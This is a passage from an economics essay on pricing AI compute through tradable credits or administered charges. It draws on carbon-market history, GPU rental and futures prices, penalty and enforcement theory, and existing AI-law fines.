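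| EU carbon allowances | €30 a tonne (April 2006) | under €0.20 (2007) | too many credits, no banking into 2008 |
| RECLAIM nitrogen oxide credits, Los Angeles area | about $4,000 a ton (1999) | about $45,000 on average (2000) | surge in demand |
| US ethanol credits | a few cents a gallon (2012) | about $1.40 (July 2013) | rising target, limited room for more ethanol |
| California low-carbon fuel credits | about $200 a tonne (2020) | about $70 (2023) | clean fuel earned credits faster than the rules used them up |
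| EU carbon allowances | €90 a tonne (January 2026) | €64 (March 2026) | expected rule change, energy shock |

### A cap set without data

The EU's carbon market began just over three years after it was proposed in 2001, and Ellerman and Joskow describe its first period, from 2005 to 2007, as a trial. National governments decided how many allowances to give out. According to EDF and IETA (2013), an environmental group and a trade association for emissions trading, the European Commission had no accurate figures for each country's emissions. Traders also lacked these figures.

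In spring 2006 governments published the first year's emissions, which were about 4% lower than the allowances issued. The trade publication NS Energy reported that the price fell 35% in one day after the Czech, Estonian, French and Dutch figures appeared. It fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). The following year it fell below €0.20. Ifri, a French think tank, saw nothing wrong in principle with a price falling on news of a surplus, but the number of allowances was fixed until the end of 2007, so governments could not cut the supply to raise the price.

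A 4% surplus can do this because the price under a loose cap is already close to zero. Suppose the authority in the example issues 27 credits, 10% fewer than the 30 units developers would use without a cap. Credits trade at 0.0023. If compute then turns out to be 20% less valuable than expected, developers want only 26.8 units and the credits become worthless. With a cap of 15, the same mistake would lower the price from 0.03 to 0.022. Prices are therefore most likely to collapse if an authority starts with a loose cap, much as the AI Futures Project starts with a gentle safety requirement.

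The first compute cap would also rest on poor data, since developers don't publish their usage. Traders in Europe's carbon market learned a whole year's emissions within a few days. But if companies published their compute use every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, traders would see a surplus build up gradually and the price would probably fall in smaller steps.

### A surge that nobody could meet

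RECLAIM is an emissions credit market that the Los Angeles area's air quality regulator opened in 1994. Its early caps were generous and credits were cheap, so many power stations put off buying equipment to cut their nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. In 2000 California ran short of electricity, and old gas-fired stations ran far more than anyone had planned, so they needed more credits. Pollution controls take a year or more to install, and the rules didn't let companies save unused credits from earlier years. Emissions went over the cap that year even though the price of credits rose tenfold.

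In 2001 the regulator took the large power stations out of the market, ordered them to install controls and charged them $15,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their credits. The power stations returned to trading in 2007. Until then, the companies that had pushed up the market-set price faced an administered price instead.

AI developers can stop a research job more easily than a power company can cut off a city, but stopping can still be expensive. Suppose a training run needs 5 credits and is worth 0.50 if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't. A developer that has used 4 credits when the price jumps will pay up to 0.50, less the cost of the chips, for the fifth, even if it would never have started the run at that price.

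A single large run can also raise the price temporarily. If a third developer in the example wants 5 credits for one run and will pay up to 0.10 each, the other two have to share the remaining 10. The price rises from 0.03 to 0.08, then falls back when the run ends. Carbon markets rarely have this problem because no single power station accounts for a third of the allowances.

AI also has few buyers, though the carbon market shows that a few bidders can buy on behalf of many companies. ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by the EU's financial markets regulator, finds that ten bidders bought almost 90% of the allowances auctioned in 2025. Many of them were banks and trading firms buying for some of the more than 10,000 installations that need allowances, and ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity. In a compute market, ten bidders might be nearly everyone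 who needed credits. The economists Charles Kolstad and Frank Wolak found evidence that some power companies in the California crisis had used expensive RECLAIM credits to justify higher electricity prices, which suggests that big buyers don't always mind a high price.

### Credits the authority doesn't control

California's low-carbon fuel standard sets a gradually tightening target for the carbon intensity of transport fuel. Suppliers of dirtier fuel need credits and suppliers of cleaner fuel earn them, so this is a baseline-and-credit system with no fixed number of credits. After 2020 refiners brought large amounts of renewable diesel to California, and electric cars earned credits too. Credits don't expire, and by the end of 2023 companies held more than 20 million unused ones. The state's air board approved tougher targets in November 2024, but they took effect only in July 2025, and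 credits still traded far below their 2020 price in the following months.

Tradable shares of compute could be oversupplied in the same way, because a company's limit grows with its total compute use. Suppose capabilities research is limited to 15% of each company's total. A company using 10 units for research would have 5 credits to sell if its total were 100 units, but 20 if growth in customer service raised its total to 200. The price of research credits would then fall during a boom, when the authority would presumably want it to rise.

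Prices of US renewable fuel credits have moved mostly because of federal decisions. Refiners must hand in credits to show that enough biofuel went into the country's fuel. A 2007 law set rising targets up to 2022 on the assumption that Americans would keep using more petrol, but they didn't. Ordinary petrol contains at most about 10% ethanol, and by 2013 the targets were about to require more than that. Credits rose from a few cents to about $1.40. Then the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the programme, signalled that it would lower the next year's target, and prices fell to around 20 or 30 cents by the autumn. Lade, Lin Lawell and Smith (2018), in *Policy Shocks and Market-Based Regulations*, estimated that the largest of three such announcements cut the value of the industry's 2013 obligation by $7 billion. Prices slumped again in 2018, after the agency excused more small refineries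 from the rules.

Politics has also moved the price of European allowances. The price fell by more than a third on one day in April 2013, when the European Parliament rejected a plan to postpone some auctions. In early 2026 it dropped 29% from its January peak while traders waited for a review of the market's rules, though ESMA notes that war in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices at the time. In July the Commission proposed a reform that would let companies keep free permits for longer and use international credits from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026).

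By the end of October the price was back at €88.86. Nasz Dziennik's *W październiku wzrosły ceny uprawnień do emisji CO2* (2026) attributes this mainly to expensive natural gas, which makes coal more attractive to power companies. Burning coal requires more allowances than burning gas. Bank of America's analysts expect up to €100 this winter and less than €80 in the second half of 2027, according to The Tribune's *BofA sees EU carbon prices rising to USD 112/tonne* (2026). These price changes have little to do with the climate, because a cap on emissions passes changes in the energy market into the allowance price.

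I expect rule changes to be the most frequent cause of price swings in a compute market. The authority would have to revise its caps for new algorithms, reclassify workloads and update the conversion rates between chips, and each decision would change a credit's value.

### What banking does to a price

The EU's first-period allowances were worthless after 2007 because companies couldn't bank them for use in the second period. Late that year, an allowance for 2007 cost a few cents, while a contract for an allowance delivered in 2008 cost more than €20. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2007) argues that prices fell so low because of this ban as well as the surplus of allowances. When holders can bank allowances, the price should rise at about the rate of interest, because they can choose between selling now and selling later. First-period prices didn't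 follow this pattern. A later version of the paper reports statistical evidence that France's and Poland's decisions to ban banking contributed to the low prices, and *Banking and Borrowing in the EU ETS* reaches a similar conclusion about the ban as a whole.

Banking can smooth out a surge if developers expect it. Suppose the authority in the example issues 15 credits a year, interest is zero, and everyone knows that compute will be four times as valuable next year.

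| | Price this year | Price next year | Use this year | Use next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banking | 0.03 | 0.15 | 15 | 15 |
| Banking | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10 | 20 |

Developers save 5 credits this year, which raises this year's price and lowers next year's until the two are equal. If the surge is unexpected, banking doesn't help, because nobody has saved for it. New training methods are often unexpected, at least to the companies that didn't invent them. Smoothing prices also reduces safety, because use next year reaches 20 units, a third above that year's cap.

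Banking also raises the credit price during a slump and lowers it afterwards. Suppose compute is worth a quarter of its usual value this year and recovers next year. Without banking, credits are worth nothing this year and 0.03 next year. With banking, they trade at 0.0125 in both years. Developers again use 10 units this year and 20 next year, so the slump loosens the following year's limit.

The EU carbon market has had a surplus of allowances since the financial crisis. Factories closed or cut output after 2008, but governments kept issuing allowances under caps they had set earlier, and companies banked the ones they didn't need. The surplus was 2.1 billion allowances in January 2013 (EDF 2015), and the price was below €10 for most of the next five years. At the end of 2025 the surplus was still about 1.02 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction,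 cutting auction volumes*), nearly a year of the market's emissions. The EU has had to build a reserve to absorb it. Without banking, the price would probably have fallen to zero in the crisis, as it did in 2007, but the surplus would have disappeared at the end of the trading period.

### What chips cost to rent

The nearest evidence on compute itself is the price of renting chips. The consultancy BCG says an hour on Nvidia's H100 cost around $8 at the peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. By October the H100 cost $2.77 and the newer B200 $5.86, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, which attributes the sharp swings to how long it takes to add capacity. BCG also mentions spikes in demand just after a company launches a new model.

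These figures are rough. Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset* compares two published indices of H100 rents. The gap between them was about 10% in June 2026, down from 40% two months earlier. The higher index includes prices that sellers quote, while the lower one counts only completed deals. Most deals are private, and neither index is likely to cover more than a small part of the market. Big developers mostly sign long contracts instead of paying these hourly rates. BCG reports that customers have committed to about 92% of new data centre capacity before it is built.

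Still, a fall of three quarters in under two years is a big move for a market in which supply can respond. When rents are high, chip makers and data centre companies build more, which brings rents down. A cap fixes the number of credits, so their price would probably swing more than rents do when demand changes. The size of the swing would depend on how much of the demand came from developers that needed credits.

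### Compute futures

Exchanges and startups are trying to let companies insure themselves against changes in chip rents. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. A company that expects to need chips in a year buys one, and when it expires, the seller pays the company the difference in cash if the market price is above the fixed price. If the market price is below it, the company pays the seller the difference.

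The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). In August, the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, had asked for comment on topics including manipulation and customer protection (The Standard). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to a long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*), but the CFTC extended the review. The regulator had worried about manipulation because rents are opaque and a few suppliers control them, according to UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* (2026), which relayed the Financial Times. By late October the CFTC had more than 100 responses to read (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

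Compute futures already trade outside the US, while the CFTC is still reviewing CME's contracts. An exchange in Bermuda offers them, and trading began on an EU-regulated venue on 3 December. The company that supplies the venue's technology announced the launch in *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), which gives 8 January 2027 as the end of the CFTC's review. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), released the same day, says the EU venue's contracts pay out according to an estimate of the US rental rate for one year of reserved capacity.

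A contract like that does not protect a developer against a rise in the price of credits. In the example, the last unit of compute under a cap of 15 is worth 0.04, which the developer pays as 0.01 in rent and 0.03 for a credit. If rent doubles to 0.02, the most anyone will pay for a credit falls to 0.02, which offsets the rise in rent and leaves the total at 0.04. Buying rental futures would therefore add risk. The developer would receive 0.01 on its futures and pay 0.03 in all if rent doubled, but if rent halved, credits would rise to 0.035, it would owe 0.005 on its futures, and its total would be 0.045.

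The futures also fail to pay out when the credit price jumps for other reasons. If the authority cuts the cap from 15 to 10, the credit price rises from 0.03 to 0.08, but developers rent fewer chips. Rents are then more likely to fall than to rise, and if they fall, the futures lose money. H100 rents give an idea of how far credit prices and rents could diverge. If the last hour of research on an H100 had stayed worth $10 from 2024 to 2025, a credit for that hour would have cost $2 when rent was $8, and $8.04 when rent was $1.96.

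Rental futures would still be useful to a developer that received all the credits it needed for free, or for work that needed no credits. Everyone else would want futures on the credits themselves. Companies in carbon markets already have these. ESMA counted an average of 917 holders of positions in EU allowance derivatives per day in 2025, including 425 investment funds. It is unclear whether banks and funds would take the other side of trades in compute credits when a regulator could change the cap at short notice, and they might do so only for a large premium.

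### Steady prices that jump

An administered price avoids nearly all of these movements between reviews. The EU's carbon charge on imports shows the difference quite well, although its price follows the carbon market by formula. Importers of goods such as steel must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making them. For 2026 the European Commission sets one certificate price per quarter, the average price in its allowance auctions. *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (SteelOrbis, 2026) lists the first three as €75.36, €75.28 and €82.32. During the first quarter, allowances traded between €64 and €90. The official price rose 9.4% in a single step in the third quarter, and importers learned the new price only after the quarter ended, because that is when the Commission publishes it. The Commission will switch to weekly prices in 2027.

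A price that an authority chooses itself can make bigger jumps. In the example, correcting the trial price of 0.01 triples it in one step. Politicians can also remove the charge. Congress did this with the penalty for missing fuel-economy standards, and Australia did it in 2014 with a carbon price that had begun two years earlier at A$23 a tonne.

The chance of repeal lowers the price that companies plan for. If developers think there is a 20% chance each year that the government will scrap the charge of 0.03, the chance that it survives three years is about 51%, and a company planning a data centre to open then would expect an average charge of roughly 0.015. A credit scheme could also be repealed, but companies that have banked credits would lose money, which gives them some reason to defend the scheme that developers paying a charge don't have.

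### Whether swings put companies off investing

Suppose a developer can spend 0.25 on something that saves it one credit a year for ten years. At a steady price of 0.03 it saves 0.30, a gain of 0.05. Now suppose the credit price is 0.03 this year but from next year will stay at either 0.05 or 0.01, with equal odds. The average price is still 0.03, so investing now still gains 0.05 on average. But if the developer waits a year and invests only if the price rises, with nine years of savings left, it gains 0.20 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. That averages 0.10, so it waits.

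Blyth and colleagues (2007), in *Investment Risks under Uncertain Climate Change Policy*, modelled power companies making this sort of choice. They found that the sooner an unpredictable policy change was due, the larger the return companies needed before they would build. Long, predictable periods between policy decisions lowered that return. This counts against credit markets with frequent rule changes, and equally against an administered price with an unpredictable review next year.

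Price swings may matter less than they appear to. Zhao (2003), in *Irreversible Abatement Investment under Cost Uncertainties*, pointed out that permit prices move because the cost of cutting emissions is uncertain, and that this uncertainty also reduces the incentive to invest under a fixed charge. In Zhao's model, this reduction is larger under a charge than under permits. Aldy and Armitage instead favour a fixed price when companies make mistakes in forecasting permit prices. The two conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about how well companies forecast. AI developers would have no price history to learn from in the early years of a scheme, so Aldy and Armitage's assumption looks more realistic for that period.

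European companies responded to the carbon market despite its price crash. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, compared companies in the market with similar ones outside it and estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it covered. They didn't compare it with a steady tax, which might have raised patenting even more.

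The public fairly clearly wants investment that saves carbon credits, since a cleaner furnace means less pollution. It is much less obvious that the public wants investment that saves compute credits, which often means developing a better training algorithm. If the scheme is meant to pace AI development, the authority may not mind much if an unpredictable credit price discourages some of that work, or some data centres. It would mind if developers put off work it wanted, such as moving chips to safety research or building the systems that log and verify each job.

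## Penalties and deterrence under each kind of price

A developer that is short of a credit can buy one, or go without and risk being caught. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) started the economic study of such choices, in which an offender weighs the gain against the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A developer that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk buys the credit if its price is below the expected penalty and goes without if it is above.

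### When a credit costs more than cheating

Suppose the penalty in the running example is 0.20 for each missing credit, and auditors catch half of all violations. The expected penalty is 0.10, more than three times the credit price of 0.03, so both developers buy credits for everything they run. If compute then becomes four times as valuable, the credit price rises to 0.10 rather than the 0.15 it would reach with full compliance, because nobody pays more for a credit than the expected penalty for not having one. The developers keep adding units until the next one is worth 0.11, which covers 0.01 for chips and 0.10 for either a credit or the expected penalty. Total use is 6/√0.11, or about 18.1 units, of which 3.1 have no credit.

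The weak penalty acts as an unannounced price ceiling. Like a ceiling, it relieves developers when compute turns out to be worth far more than the authority expected. *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs* (Stranlund, 2007) describes a consequence found by the economist Juan-Pablo Montero. Weak enforcement makes a cap behave a little like a tax, so a tax loses much of its advantage over a cap when costs are uncertain. In the example, the weakly enforced cap still holds use to 18.1 units, whereas a fixed price of 0.03 would let it reach 30.

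But an accidental ceiling is a bad one because its level depends on what each developer privately believes about the auditors, so the boldest developer gets the cheapest compute. The authority also can't detect the problem from the credit price, since a price of 0.10 looks like an ordinary response to higher demand.

According to Stranlund, avoiding this requires a chance of detection at least equal to the credit price divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 0.20, auditors need to catch 15% of violations when credits cost 0.03, and 75% when they should cost 0.15. Few audit offices could increase their detection rate fivefold during a boom.

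### Keeping the penalty above the price

An authority that administers the price avoids this problem. If it charges 0.03 and catches half of violations, any penalty above 0.06 is enough to deter them, and remains enough when demand quadruples because the price doesn't change. The law can define the penalty as a multiple of the price, so that the penalty rises whenever a review raises the price.

When credits are traded, legislators can set a penalty high enough for any price they foresee, but a later price rise can shrink the margin. The US sulphur dioxide programme, which makes power stations hand in an allowance for each ton they emit, set its penalty at $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars. Allowances rarely cost more than $200 in the programme's first decade, but late in 2005 they briefly reached about $1,600. Inflation had raised the penalty to about $3,000 by then, so it had gone from about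 ten times the allowance price to less than twice. In the example, a penalty ten times the starting price would be 0.30. If half of violations are caught, the expected penalty is 0.15, which only just matches the price after the surge.

The authority can instead tie the penalty to the market price. If the penalty is always h times the price, the chance of detection needed to deter violations is always 1/h, and the authority doesn't need to know what compute is worth to developers. A US proposal called Clear Skies, which Congress never passed, would have charged three times the latest auction price.

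Setting the penalty as a multiple of the latest auction price is risky if prices move quickly. If the last auction cleared at 0.03 and the surge came a month later, the penalty would be 0.09 and the expected penalty 0.045. Use would rise to about 25.6 units, far more than under the fixed penalty of 0.20. The multiple should apply to the highest price in the period, or at least to the price on the day developers hand in their credits.

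A penalty tied to the market price can also collapse. If the penalty is three times the current price but auditors catch only 30% of violations, the expected penalty is always 0.9 times the price, so going without credits is slightly cheaper than buying them. Sellers cut their prices to find buyers, the penalty falls too, and in theory both reach zero. At the same 30% detection rate, a fixed penalty of 0.20 would have kept the cap intact at normal demand. Charging a fixed amount or the multiple, whichever is higher, would prevent the collapse.

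### What one cheat does to everyone else

Most theory assumes that all firms expect the same chance of getting caught. Suppose instead that demand is normal, the penalty is 0.20, and the larger developer thinks its chance of getting caught is only 10%. It won't pay more than 0.02 for a credit, so the market price falls to 0.02. The larger developer then uses 11.5 units but holds credits for only about 9.2. The honest developer uses 5.8, which brings total use to 17.3.

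Malik's *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (1990) shows that cheating lowers the permit price whenever the chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of the violation. In small markets, one firm's cheating can noticeably change what the others do. Malik adds that a firm may revise its view after getting caught. Here, if the larger developer did so after being fined, it would go back to buying all its credits, the price would return to 0.03, and the honest developer would have to cut back.

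Under an administered price of 0.03, the larger developer would still hide its compute and use 11.5 units. The smaller one would stay at 5, for a total of 16.5. Cheating on a fixed charge costs the authority revenue but doesn't make compute cheaper for anyone else.

### Penalties for false reports

Developers would report their own compute under any realistic scheme, so the authority could penalize false reports as well as shortfalls. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, find that self-reporting can save on monitoring if a false report carries its own penalty. In the example, a developer that admits a shortfall pays 0.20 for certain. Suppose one caught hiding it pays 0.20 for the missing credit and another 0.20 for the false report. With a 50% chance of detection, hiding a unit costs 0.20 on average,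 more than the 0.15 that a credit should cost after the surge, so the cap holds with the same number of audits.

Dean and Larsen would do something similar with the compute reports they propose, first including them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to have the company check them carefully. This would help against honest mistakes and careless staff, though they accept that executives could still lie, or that employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge.

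If the escalating penalties in Christoph's permit scheme mean a higher rate for each further missing credit, Stranlund offers a reason to prefer a flat rate. Suppose credits cost 0.12, half of violations are caught, and the penalty starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.10 for each missing credit. A developer goes short by 0.4 of a credit, where the penalty rate reaches 0.24 and the expected penalty equals the price of a credit. With the same audits, a flat penalty slightly above 0.24 would remove the reason to go short, and the authority wouldn't have to spend anything on collecting fines. Escalation for repeat offenders is different because it punishes a history of cheating.

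### Making up the missing credits

A company that exceeds its allowances in the EU's carbon market pays a penalty for each excess tonne, set at €100 for 2008 and raised with inflation since 2013. It must also hand in the missing allowances the following year. Without that second rule, the penalty would cap the allowance price, at a level not far above the €88.86 that allowances cost at the end of October 2026. Because of the rule, falling short costs the penalty plus the price of an allowance, however high that price goes. Companies responsible for more than 99% of covered emissions usually comply.

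The US sulphur dioxide programme fines power stations for each ton of excess emissions and deducts the excess from their allocation for the next year. The fine, which had reached $2,581 a ton by 1998, is meant to be automatic. Stranlund and Chavez report perfect compliance from the start of the programme through 1998. The penalties are only part of the reason, because power stations must also fit monitors that measure emissions continuously, and the regulator reviews every report. Compute logs would be easier to falsify than readings from these monitors.

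In the example, a make-good rule keeps the cap of 15 in place after the surge, with no higher penalty and no extra audits. A developer caught short owes the 0.20 penalty and a credit worth 0.15, so going short costs it 0.175 on average, more than buying a credit now. If the credit price stays the same from year to year, developers comply up to a price of qF/(1 - q), where q is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Without the rule, they comply only up to qF.

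| Chance of detection | Highest price at which developers comply, penalty only | With missing credits owed as well |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.80 |

The make-good rule deters violations much more strongly when auditors catch most of them than when they miss most. An earlier US programme for nitrogen oxides relied mainly on deducting three allowances for every one missing. If the price is steady and auditors catch more than a third of violations, a three-for-one rule is a sufficient deterrent without a fine.

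Developers could abuse the rule to borrow. If everyone expects the surge to pass and credits to cost 0.03 next year, developers will go short now, because that costs 0.115 on average and a credit costs 0.15. A developer that expects Congress to repeal the scheme has even less reason to worry about next year's debt.

The rule also suits carbon better than compute. Emitting an extra tonne this year and one tonne less the next leaves the atmosphere much as it would have been. But a developer that exceeds its credits to train a dangerous model keeps that model even if it does less research the following year.

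### Fee or punishment

So far this section has treated the penalty as just another cost. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law professor Robert Cooter objected to treating all payments this way. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* summarises the distinction between a price, which someone pays for doing something permitted, and a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. A price depends on the harm done, while a sanction also rises with intent and repetition. Courts generally treat a parking fine as a price and a drunk-driving penalty as a sanction.

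Officials need to know less to set a sanction than to set a price. In the example, any penalty above 0.06 keeps use at 15 units at normal demand when auditors catch half of violations. Errors in an administered price affect use much more, since raising the price from 0.03 to 0.06 cuts use to 11.3 units. According to Living Economics, prices work best when officials can judge the social cost of an activity and private people can judge its benefits. Sanctions work best where people already share a standard of conduct.

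In Cooter's terms, a price is a payment for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A credit price is a price, and the penalty for a missing credit should be a sanction, but it can easily become a price. Several European luxury carmakers paid the American fuel-economy penalty year after year and kept selling the same cars, which was lawful and, because the penalty was so low, probably sensible.

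### The nursery experiment

A small fine might encourage the behaviour it is meant to discourage. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. In the fifth week, six nurseries chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Parents paid about $380 a month for a place. The nurseries dropped the fine in the seventeenth week without explanation.

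| Late pick-ups per nursery per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nurseries with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four nurseries without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't decide between them. Parents may have worried about some unspecified consequence, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine the worst that was likely to happen. Or they may have been reluctant to take advantage of a generous teacher until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Neither explanation implies that large fines fail, and Gneezy and Rustichini say a large enough one would reduce lateness.

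The experiment became famous, and its data drew criticism. A 2005 post on the economics website Econlib quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who looked into how the researchers collected the data. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to speak to the teachers. In later online survey experiments, people presented with the same situation said they would be late less often with a fine and would return to their old habits without it. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but the doubling in Haifa is one result from ten nurseries.

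A laboratory test supports a narrower version of the idea. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task and let them break the agreement, which left a partner with more work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine or a proportionate one, because fines made selfish people more reliable and considerate people less so. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, considerate people became more reliable, apparently because they no longer saw it as compensation.

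AI companies are very different from parents, and their finance departments probably feel little guilt. The information explanation applies better to them. A developer that broke a pacing pledge today could expect angry staff, bad publicity and perhaps harsher laws, but it couldn't put a figure on any of these, whereas a modest penalty would be a known amount. The laboratory result is also a mild argument against paying penalties into a fund for AI safety, since companies might then present an overrun as a contribution.

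### What AI laws charge now

The fines in existing AI laws show what legislators have been willing to impose. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

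A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs far more than the American fines. An H100 running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a reasonable rate in practice, would need about 69 million hours to complete it. At the October 2026 rent of $2.77 an hour, that would cost about $190 million. If credits cost three times as much as the computing, as in the example, the credits for this run would cost about $570 million.

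| Maximum fine | Expected fine if half of violations are caught |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | $0.5 million |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | $1.5 million |
| 3% of turnover (EU), for a developer with sales of $30 billion | $450 million |
| €15 million (EU), for a start-up with almost no sales | €7.5 million |

None of these would persuade a developer that cared only about money to buy $570 million of credits. The EU's 3% fine would be enough only for developers with annual sales above about $38 billion. It is weakest against a well-funded start-up that has no product yet and spends everything on research, a kind of company that would be especially important for a pacing scheme to reach.

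The comparison is a bit unfair to these laws, because they mostly punish failures to report, publish or follow a safety plan, and complying with them costs much less than $570 million. But a credit scheme could not rely on their existing fines. A maximum fine per violation is also unsuitable, because once a developer owes the maximum, using more chip-hours adds nothing to the fine. A penalty for each missing credit would avoid this problem because it keeps growing with the overrun.

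### Companies that can't pay

By Becker's reasoning, a regulator can audit less often if it raises the fine, but only up to the amount the developer can pay. If auditors caught only 10% of violations, the penalty would have to be $5.7 billion to match $570 million of credits. A start-up with $2 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected penalty at 10% detection is at most $200 million. Auditors would have to catch at least 28.5% of violations to make it buy the credits, however large the statutory fine.

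Developers in a race may discount the penalty further. Suppose a company believes that one big training run will either put it ahead of everyone or leave it bankrupt. If the run succeeds, it can pay almost any fine from the proceeds. If the run fails, the regulator will rank behind the company's other creditors, or at least compete with them, for whatever money is left. The authority could ask for a deposit before a large run starts, as some governments do with mining companies that must later restore the land, but a deposit large enough to be effective would keep small companies out.

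Economists usually advise governments to use fines first, because collecting money costs little, and prison only when offenders can't pay enough. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) survey this work in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. For compute, executives who sign false reports would be the ones risking prison. US law already threatens prison for executives who knowingly certify false company accounts, so criminal penalties would back the financial disclosures that Dean and Larsen suggest, at least for companies that have to file such accounts.

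Fines don't help if the harm is a catastrophe. A regulator that fines a carbon polluter can spend the money on cutting emissions somewhere else, but if a model trained without credits caused mass deaths, the victims could not be compensated, and the company would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage. Christoph says the random audits would not try to police every run in real time. That is sensible for routine overuse, where a few missed violations push the total slightly over the cap, but much less reassuring for the rare run that might be dangerous by itself, which somebody has to stop before it finishes.

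### Taking away the compute

Cloud companies can stop a training run. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that compute providers verify their customers' identities, keep records of what they use, and restrict access for those who break the rules. Airlines already do a similar job for governments, since they check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use billing information and basic technical data to tell large training runs from other work and measure the compute. Providers could not check details such as the training data without seeing the customer's code.

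A credit scheme could also have providers collect the credits before a job runs. Customers without credits would get no chips, so the authority would no longer depend on catching them afterwards. This would work under either kind of price.

Losing access to compute also has an advantage over a fixed fine because the punishment grows with the value of compute. In the example, the larger developer uses 10 units. If the authority halves that for a year, the developer loses 0.4 of benefit and saves 0.2 on chips and credits, for a net loss of 0.2. After compute quadruples in value, the same cut produces a net loss of 0.8. Credits are five times as expensive by then, so the deterrent nearly keeps pace with their price without any change to the law.

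Regulators may hesitate to cut off a large developer's compute because that would also cut off its customers, including hospitals and software companies that did nothing wrong. The authority could suspend only research compute and leave customer service running, if the logs reliably separate the two. It could also bar an offender from the next credit auction, or order it to delete a model trained in violation of the rules. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered deletions in privacy cases, including one in 2021 against the photo app company Everalbum. However, researchers keep what they learned from training a deleted model, and copies may survive.

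The biggest gap is that some of the most advanced developers own their chips, or rent them from a cloud company that is also their investor. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies that supply their own compute, but a company can't be relied on to cut itself off. For those developers, an outside auditor would need the power to halt jobs directly. Developers could also turn to providers abroad, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

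## Reasons to buy, hoard or avoid credits

A developer facing a credit price can buy credits, bank them for later, use less compute, get more work out of each unit, classify the work as exempt, move it out of the regulator's reach, or cheat. How attractive each option looks depends partly on whether the price is administered or set by the market.

| Response | Administered price | Market-set price |
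|---|---|---|
| Use less compute | Each developer cuts back until its last unit is worth the charge | The cap fixes the total, and trading decides who cuts back |
| Use compute more efficiently | Developers know the saving per unit until the next review | The saving changes with the credit price |
| Buy credits | The authority sells as many as anyone wants | Developers buy at auction or from rivals, who may refuse to sell |
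| Bank credits | Pays off only before an announced rise | Pays off whenever developers expect a higher price |
| Relabel work | Mostly costs the authority revenue | Adds to total use |
| Move work elsewhere | Continues for as long as elsewhere is cheaper | Credits get cheaper as work leaves, so some of it stays |

Suppose the two developers in the running example can pass off 3 units of covered work as exempt. Each relabelled unit saves 0.03 at a fixed price of 0.03, but 0.018 under a cap of 15, because relabelling lowers the credit price there. If compute becomes four times as valuable, the saving rises to 0.10 under the cap and stays at 0.03 at the fixed price. Splitting a company to collect several exemptions and moving abroad also become more profitable as credits get more expensive.

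Under a cap, one developer's efficiency gains can let its rivals buy more compute. In the example, if the larger developer learns to get four times as much work from each unit, it wants fewer credits, the price falls to 0.008, and its smaller rival buys 7.5 units instead of 5. At a fixed price, the rival would still buy 5.

### When one trader can move the price

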